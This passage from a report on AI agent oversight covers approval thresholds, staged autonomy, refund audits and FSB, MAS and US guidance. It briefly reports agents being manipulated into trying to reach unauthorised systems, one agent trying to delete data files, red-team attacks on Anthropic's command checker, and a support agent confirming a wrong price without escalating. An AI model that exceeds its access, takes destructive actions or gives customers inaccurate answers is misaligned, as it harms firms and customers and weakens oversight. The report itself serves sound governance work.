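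Separation of duties should also cover the supplier records used to make payments. An agent that can both change a supplier's account number and prepare an invoice can effectively choose where the money goes, and an approver who sees only the supplier's name won't notice. Splitting these tasks between two agents doesn't make the process safer if they share a login or if one follows the other's instructions.

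An approval should apply to one exact payment. Suppose an employee approves a payment of $18,400 to a supplier's account ending in 4417, and the agent then reads a forged email and changes the account to one ending in 9082. The payment system should compare the amount, payee and account with those the employee saw, and refuse the payment if any differ. The approval should also expire and work only once. Otherwise, the agent could repeat the payment after a network error, and both payments would appear approved.

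EU law already applies this idea to many online payments. Under the technical standards for strong customer authentication, the payer must see the amount and the payee, and the code that authorises the payment must be specific to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. Dedicated payment systems for businesses can be exempt if the authorities accept that they are equally secure.

The same standards let a payment provider skip authentication on lower-risk payments, and link the permitted amount to the provider's measured fraud rate. For remote card payments, the limits are:

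| Payment of up to | Highest permitted fraud rate |
|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% |
| €250 | 0.06% |
| €500 | 0.01% |

The provider must also analyse the risk of each transaction, and may not use the exemption on a payment that looks abnormal. If payments at the limit have the permitted fraud rate, the expected fraud per payment is between five and 15 cents. A provider that wants to let larger payments through must first show that it stops more fraud. A firm could set its agent's limits in the same way, so that a manager who wants a higher limit has to provide evidence for it.

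### The FSB's final text on agents

The FSB published its draft on 10 June 2026 and its final guidance on 15 October. Neither is binding. The final text contains 12 voluntary practices that firms can adapt to their size and risks, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). Four cover governing the whole organisation, and eight cover managing AI from design to retirement.

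The draft's oversight options include approval of every decision, stop switches, appeals and "AI-in-the-loop", in which software monitors other software and alerts people when something needs their attention. The FSB expects firms to need this as they use AI in more places. But the monitor has its own cut-off for raising alerts, so a bank that counts only the alerts won't know what the monitor missed. Checking a sample of the cases below the cut-off (below-the-line sampling) would work here, as it does for money laundering.

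The draft recommends that firms reward reviewers for the quality of their decisions and assign monitoring to staff who did not build the system. Firms should also define in advance when a system should move from one form of oversight to another. For example, a bank might decide to require human approval of every transaction again if its payment agent makes three wrong payments in a week.

The final text is firmer about agents. More intensive human oversight "will be critical" in higher-risk uses, and firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to the broadcaster CNA. These triggers can depend on more than the size of a payment. A bank could require approval for a first payment to a new account, for an action outside the agent's assigned task, or for any payment after the agent has read an email from outside the bank. A $300 payment that meets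 two of these conditions may deserve more attention than a routine $30,000 one.

The FSB also removed a suggestion that firms adapt their personnel controls to agents and treat them as "synthetic employees". In its place, the FSB warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). Agents' abilities can also change when they get a new tool or prompt.

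A manager may reasonably raise an employee's approval limit after a year of good work, because the same person will be making the decisions next year. An AI agent's record is weaker evidence if the developer has since updated the model or the bank has connected the agent to another system. Some personnel controls remain useful because they don't depend on the agent behaving like an employee, such as giving each agent a separate identity and removing its access when its task ends.

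One of the report's case studies shows why the triggers need to be outside the agent. DIGIT reports that during tests at a large life insurer, people could manipulate AI agents into trying to access systems the agents had no authority to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

### Objections to fixed rules

The FSB's practices are voluntary, but Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) expects them to influence supervisors and advises firms to compare their own governance with them. A bank that ignores them may still have to explain to an examiner why its agent can make a $50,000 payment without human sign-off.

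The Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body for large financial firms, welcomed the draft in its July response (GFMA (2026)) but opposed turning the practices and case studies into prescriptive rules. Others that sent comments include banking associations from the US, Germany and Spain (FSB (2026)).

The objection is reasonable when a rule would set a specific number, since no single limit suits every firm. Case studies can cause a similar problem if an examiner treats one insurer's solution as the standard, because other firms might then copy a control that doesn't suit their systems. Rules about specific technology also become outdated quickly, as the FSB found when it dropped its own advice about agents after four months.

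But wholly flexible guidance lets a firm set a limit so high that it never stops anything, and a careful firm bears costs that its competitors avoid. The rules for trading and payments offer a middle way. The SEC requires every broker to have a limit that blocks orders, but lets the broker choose the figure. The EU's payment standards set figures that depend on measured fraud. A rule for agents could likewise require an enforced limit and a tested catch rate without prescribing the amount at which a person must approve a payment.

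### Supervision in Singapore and the United States

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions. A firm's board would have to oversee AI risk. The firm would have to keep an inventory of its AI uses and assess how much each one matters. The assessment would cover the possible impact, the AI's complexity and the firm's reliance on it, including how much the AI may do without human involvement.

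MAS can consider how well a firm follows its guidelines when it judges the firm's overall risk, so they have more practical force than the FSB's menu. The guidelines are not law, however, and breaking one is not an offence.

It makes sense for a risk assessment to consider how much a bank relies on a model, because the same credit model does more damage if it refuses loans by itself than if it advises an underwriter. But this also tempts firms to claim a lower risk by adding a reviewer, so a bank should measure what share of the model's errors the underwriter catches before it lowers the model's risk rating.

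US bank regulators have approached the subject through model risk, the danger of losses from a model that is wrong or misused. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued the best-known guidance, SR 11-7, in 2011. They asked banks to document their models, test them independently and compare their predictions with what happened. The guidance's central idea was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who are independent enough to question a model and influential enough to change it.

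Model validation takes place before and during a model's use and doesn't involve a person in each decision. For example, a validator might find that a credit model underestimates defaults among self-employed applicants, and the bank could then send all their applications to an underwriter until it fixes the model.

In April 2026, the federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with revised guidance. It sets out principles rather than detailed rules, isn't legally binding, and excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology is changing quickly. It therefore covers a bank's statistical credit model but not an agent that reads the model's score and writes to the applicant.

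The exclusion doesn't exempt the agent from binding law. If the agent sends a refusal with the wrong reasons, the lender has still broken Regulation B, and if it sends a stock-market order through a broker, the broker's limits under Rule 15c3-5 still apply. But the bank lacks an agreed standard for testing the agent before it starts work. The bank can still apply effective challenge by having people who didn't build the agent try to make it exceed its authority, and letting them delay the launch if they succeed.

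## Changing thresholds after launch

When the retailer's agent starts work, the retailer knows how the agent did in tests but not how it will handle real customers who want money. The retailer should therefore start with more human review than it expects to need, and relax the threshold as evidence arrives. It should also decide beforehand what would make it tighten the threshold again.

### Giving an agent authority in stages

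In a staged release, the agent first proposes a decision on every refund, but employees decide without seeing the proposal. Then employees see its recommendations and approve or reject each refund. Next, the agent pays small refunds by itself, and if that goes well, the retailer raises the limit. Utah's prescription pilot also moves from checks before each action to checks afterwards. The figures below are invented.

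| Stage | Evidence needed to move on | Event that reverses the step |
|---|---|---|
| Run beside employees | On 1,000 carefully labelled refunds, the scores match accuracy near the planned cut-off | None, since the agent has no effect |
| Recommend | Employees catch at least 60% of planted errors | The catch rate falls below 40% |
| Pay refunds under $50 | The error rate in a random audit is clearly within the tolerance | An audit exceeds the tolerance, or one fault causes three wrong payments in a day |
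| Pay refunds up to $200 | The same audit result for the larger refunds alone, before any further increase | The same events, after which the limit returns to $50 |

Comparing the agent's decisions with employees' decisions is most informative when employees decide before seeing the agent's proposals. People tend to agree with a proposal they have already seen (automation bias), which would make the agent look more accurate than it is. When the agent and an employee disagree in the first stage, a third person should work out who was right. Otherwise the retailer will count the employee's mistakes against the agent.

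Testing the agent without letting it make payments can't reveal every problem. Fraudsters have little reason to target it until it can pay, so many of their attempts will begin only then. A $50 limit keeps the loss from each successful attempt small while the retailer learns how the attempts work.

TechRadar's *Keeping control as AI agents gain autonomy*, an opinion piece by an executive at the invoicing-software company Basware, describes a similar progression from advising to acting within limits to working independently. It recommends judging an agent by its accuracy and the rework it causes, because an agent can process invoices faster while creating more disputes with suppliers. It also says that few deployment plans describe how an agent loses authority. The article offers no data, but a manager who has no such rule when an incident occurs will be tempted to delay reducing the agent's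 authority.

Restoring human approval also requires enough staff to do the reviews. If the agent pays 50,000 refunds a quarter and each review takes six minutes, reviewing them all takes 5,000 hours a quarter, or about ten full-time employees. A retailer that has dismissed those employees can only stop the refunds or let the agent continue. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues propose a warning for this gradual loss of capacity, triggered when software handles at least 80% of the working time in a process and no regulation requires a person at any step. Each extension of the agent's authority may look safe alone, so the retailer has to track the total.

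Software can reverse some threshold changes without waiting for a manager. Anthropic made its automatic checker the default in Claude Code for individual and team plans in August 2026, but kept it optional at first for large organisations so that their administrators could review the change. If the checker blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software returns to manual approval. The rule counts only blocked actions, so dangerous commands that the checker misses do not trigger it.

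### Auditing the decisions nobody reviews

While employees approve every refund, the retailer can compare their decisions with the agent's. Once the agent pays some refunds without approval, the retailer can't see whether a reviewer would have approved them. The refunds that employees still review can't show this, because they have lower scores or larger amounts, and complaints can't show it either.

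The retailer therefore has to keep checking a random sample of the automatic payments. Software should draw the sample, because employees who choose cases themselves will tend to pick odd-looking ones. The audit should also be blind.

Suppose the agent pays 50,000 refunds of $50 to $200 in a quarter, all with confidence scores of at least 0.975. The retailer tolerates mistakes in 0.5% of them. It audits 1,000 of the payments (2%) and finds 12 errors, which gives an estimated error rate of 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6% to 2.1%. Even the low end is above the tolerance, so the retailer should tighten the threshold. If the auditors catch only 80% of the errors in the payments they check, the best estimate rises to 1.5%.

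The audit can also show where to tighten it:

| Confidence score | Refunds audited | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 or above | 800 | 2 | 0.25% |
| 0.975 to 0.99 | 200 | 10 | 5% |

Raising the cut-off to 0.99 would send about 10,000 refunds a quarter to employees, who would need 1,000 hours to review them. At $4 each, the reviews would cost $40,000. About 500 of those refunds would be wrong, and at the measured catch rate of 0.62, employees would stop 310 of them. If each mistake costs $200, that would save $62,000, so the tighter threshold would also save more than it costs.

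The retailer still can't be sure that the remaining automatic refunds meet its tolerance. The estimate of 0.25% comes from two errors in 800 cases, and its confidence interval extends to 0.9%. If the next audit covered 4,000 refunds and found ten errors, the top of the interval would fall to just under 0.5%. That audit would cost $14,000, at $3.50 of an employee's time per refund. It would avoid the other $0.50 of the usual $4 review cost, which is for delaying the customer, because the agent has already paid these refunds.

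Many audits are less conclusive. Seven errors in 1,000 would suggest a rate of 0.7%, with an interval of about 0.3% to 1.4%, so the true rate could be above or below the tolerance. The retailer could tighten the threshold for a few weeks while it checks a larger sample. Waiting for proof would be riskier, since a temporary increase in reviews would do little harm compared with a fault that continues for another quarter.

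However, a retailer that permanently changes its thresholds after every alarm will make unnecessary changes. Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated a monitor that checks for changes in agents' reasoning. When they set its alarm level with a common but unsuitable method, it flagged roughly 90% of the top-tier agents whose behaviour had not changed. They corrected the method and separated the early warning from the response to a confirmed change. The same separation would suit refund audits, because a retailer that tests 20 types of refund every month will sometimes see a bad result by chance.

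### Changes that weaken earlier evidence

An audit tests one combination of model, instructions, tools and customers. If any of these changes, the result becomes weaker evidence about future decisions.

Narayanan and Nagaraj point out that a provider can update a model on its own schedule, so an agent that a bank validated yesterday may run on a different model today. A refund that scored 0.98 under the old version might score 0.995 under the new one, and the agent would then pay it without review even though the retailer had not changed the cut-off.

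An improved automatic checker can fail on cases the old version handled. After the safety organisation Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's checker, Anthropic strengthened it, and Apollo then tested it again on attacks Anthropic had not seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

The retailer can look for such losses by running its labelled refunds through both versions. Suppose the old version makes 12 errors in 1,000 cases and the new one makes eight. The new version may have corrected nine of the old errors and added five others. If those five are all large refunds to new customers, the new version causes a greater loss despite making fewer errors.

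A new prompt can change decisions just as much. An instruction to "be generous with loyal customers" may lead the agent to accept claims it used to question. A new tool allows mistakes that earlier tests could not have covered. For example, an agent that can now issue vouchers might send both a voucher and a refund for the same parcel.

The mix of customers can also change while the software stays the same. Suppose the agent is wrong on 0.3% of household refunds and 3% of business refunds. If businesses make 5% of the claims, the overall error rate is 0.44%, which is within the tolerance. If they later make 30% of the claims, it rises to 1.11%. The retailer should therefore audit new customer groups separately, before they make enough claims to noticeably affect the overall rate.

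Narayanan and Nagaraj recommend keeping a live inventory of each agent's model version, tools, connections and prompt "hash", a short code that changes whenever the prompt does. Their system also checks regularly whether the provider has changed the model, and blocks agents without a valid test from running. An agent in the highest-risk tier needs at least 500 sample runs before it may leave development. The researchers tested only parts of this design, and only in simulation.

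The retailer doesn't need to start again after every small edit. It can rerun its labelled cases, run the new version alongside the old one for a few days without acting on its output, and then give it a small share of the refunds. The retailer should take all three steps when it adds a new payment tool, but may need only the rerun after correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt.

### Anthropic's study of autonomy in use

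Users also change thresholds themselves as they get used to an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the most detailed study of this so far. It combines data from Claude Code, where the researchers could follow whole sessions, with a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Claude. A tool call is a single action, such as running code or sending a message. The researchers used Claude to classify the calls because, for privacy reasons, they couldn't inspect the underlying data by hand.

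People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th-percentile turn grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

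In the sample from other companies' agents, 73% of calls appeared to have a person in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. The share with human involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. One likely reason is that approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many steps.

The researchers found that Claude sometimes rated actions as having human involvement when they had none, so they treat the involvement figures as upper bounds. Some agents may also have had a reviewer whom Anthropic couldn't see. The 0.8% of actions rated irreversible still amounts to about 8,000 in the sample. Almost half of all calls came from software engineering, and agents that take many steps contributed more calls, so a retailer can't assume that 0.8% of its own agent's actions are irreversible. The ratings also didn't separate real use from security tests.

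Anthropic concludes that experienced users shift from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. The rise in interruptions supports this, since people who had stopped paying attention would have little reason to interrupt more often. But only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. If that share was the same at every level of experience, interruptions of this kind rose from about 1.6% of turns to 2.9%. In another 17% of interruptions, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

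Other explanations also fit the data. The researchers acknowledge that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start than those who gave up after ten. The two averages don't show whether the users who switched off approval are the ones who interrupt.

Anthropic's later data suggest that fatigue plays a larger role. In August 2026, the company reported that 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change or delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. The software company Gusto adopted the automatic checker because constant prompts were driving its engineers to bypass permissions entirely. Some of the increase in automatic approval may come from people who want the prompts to stop.

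Neither set of data shows how many dangerous actions a monitoring user catches. People stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands in the test, but it measured approval, not monitoring. A deployer could test monitoring by planting harmless imitations of dangerous steps in sessions that run without approval.

Monitoring also depends on how quickly an action takes effect. *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, from the Tuck School of Business, describes how employees at the Chinese shopping platform Taobao watch chats handled by an AI agent. An algorithm flags chats at risk of going wrong so that a person can take over. There is time to step in during a chat, but there may not be before a payment goes through. Anthropic notes that programmers can test code before releasing it, while checking work in other fields may take as much expertise as doing it.

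Anthropic uses its findings to argue against laws that require approval of every action. The company sells AI agents, so it benefits if regulators agree. The study is good evidence that many programmers abandon step-by-step approval when they can, but it doesn't show that a retailer could safely stop approving each payment.

### Tightening after a failure

Amazon confirmed that it introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, among other safeguards, after a service interruption in December 2025. The interruption affected a service that shows cloud customers their costs, in one of the company's 39 regions. The Financial Times linked the interruption to an AI tool, but Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls.

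In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week. One kept shoppers from checking out for six hours, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). The Decoder, drawing on the Financial Times, reported that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's sign-off for all AI-assisted code changes. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon told Fortune it had no such requirement. Amazon also said in its own statement that reports of new approval rules for engineers working with AI tools were false.

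Internal documents suggest some tightening. Roytburg reports that CNBC obtained a note in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" with temporary safety practices. A temporary rule for all changes to critical systems, whether or not an engineer used AI, would be consistent with both these documents and Amazon's denial. The rule about senior sign-off remains unconfirmed.

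A rule limited to AI-written code might have missed the problem. Amazon says none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, according to the company, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the error spread further than it should have. A deployer can cover such cases by basing sign-off on what a change could damage and limiting how many systems one change can reach.

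Mitchell (2026) reports in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* that the toilet-paper company Who Gives A Crap suspended its AI customer-service agent in July 2026. Because of a typing error, an email to a customer had listed the new subscription price as $69.50 for 24 rolls, up from $66 for 48. The correct new price was $69.50 for 48 rolls, an increase of about 5%. When the customer asked about the price, the agent confirmed the wrong one and did not pass the question to an employee.

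Suspension is a sensible first response when a company doesn't know how many other customers got the same answer. Afterwards, a narrower rule may be enough. For example, the software could compare every price in a reply with the price list and hold the reply if they differ. Adding human approval without that comparison might not fix the problem, because a person who relied on the same faulty email might have made the same mistake.

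### Who may change the threshold

Loosening the refund threshold should involve three people. The customer-service manager proposes the change and supplies the audit. Someone from finance, whose pay doesn't depend on the automation rate, looks for weaknesses in the evidence. A named executive then decides. Narayanan and Nagaraj's scheme for banks divides a related task between two people. The business owner scores the harm an agent could do, and the chief risk officer or a delegate countersigns the score.

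Tightening a threshold should be easier than loosening it. A shift supervisor who sees a run of suspicious refunds should be able to stop the agent without asking anyone. An unnecessary stop delays refunds for a few hours, while a late one may let thousands of wrong payments through. Restarting should require the executive's approval, because a supervisor with a growing queue may be tempted to restart before anyone has found the fault.

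These rules fail if employees can create their own exceptions. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. The automatic checker ignores the broadest of these user-written rules, and administrators can impose a default on the whole organisation. The retailer should likewise store its refund limits where neither the agent nor an individual employee can edit them.

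Each threshold also needs a review date. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues would re-examine automated roles every quarter and roles kept for people every year. They also project how risks will change. In their example, a role scores 0.62 on regulatory exposure, below the limit of 0.70, but the score rises by 0.05 a year. Their method checks the projection after one, three and five years, so it schedules a mandatory review in year three, although the score passes 0.70 in the second year. A deployer that uses such projections should set the review for the date when the score is projected to cross the limit.

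A written record lets someone who wasn't at the meeting work out why the threshold is set at its current level. The example below has invented entries and follows from the audit of 1,000 refunds.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Refunds of $50 to $200, only to the card the customer paid with |
| New rule | Pay without review if the confidence score is at least 0.99; an employee must approve the rest |
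| Previous rule | The same, with a cut-off of 0.975 |
| Limit on repeated payments | $200 per customer in 30 days, enforced by the payment system |
| Cost assumptions | Loss of $200 per wrong refund; $4 per review; catch rate of 0.62, from 31 of 50 planted errors |
| Tolerance | 0.5% of automatic refunds wrong |
| Evidence | 12 errors in 1,000 audited refunds (1.2%, interval 0.6–2.1%); ten of them scored below 0.99 |
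| Conditions covered | Model version 4.2, prompt 17, three existing tools, household customers |
| Proposed by | Customer-service manager |
| Challenged by | Financial controller, who objects that two errors in 800 don't prove the new cut-off meets the tolerance |
| Approved by | Chief operating officer, on condition that the next audit covers 4,000 refunds |
| Loosen if | The top of the interval is below 0.5%, including for the refunds that the change would add |
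| Return to full approval if | One fault causes three wrong refunds in a day, or a listed condition changes without a new test |
| Who can stop the agent | Any shift supervisor or the engineer on duty; only the chief operating officer can restart it |
| Expires | After the next quarterly audit; without renewal, employees approve every refund |

The controller's objection stays in the record even though the executive approved the change. If the next audit finds 30 errors in 4,000 refunds, the retailer will know that someone had identified the weakness and that the larger sample was meant to test it. The retailer should also keep old versions of the record, because a customer may dispute a refund months after the rule changed.
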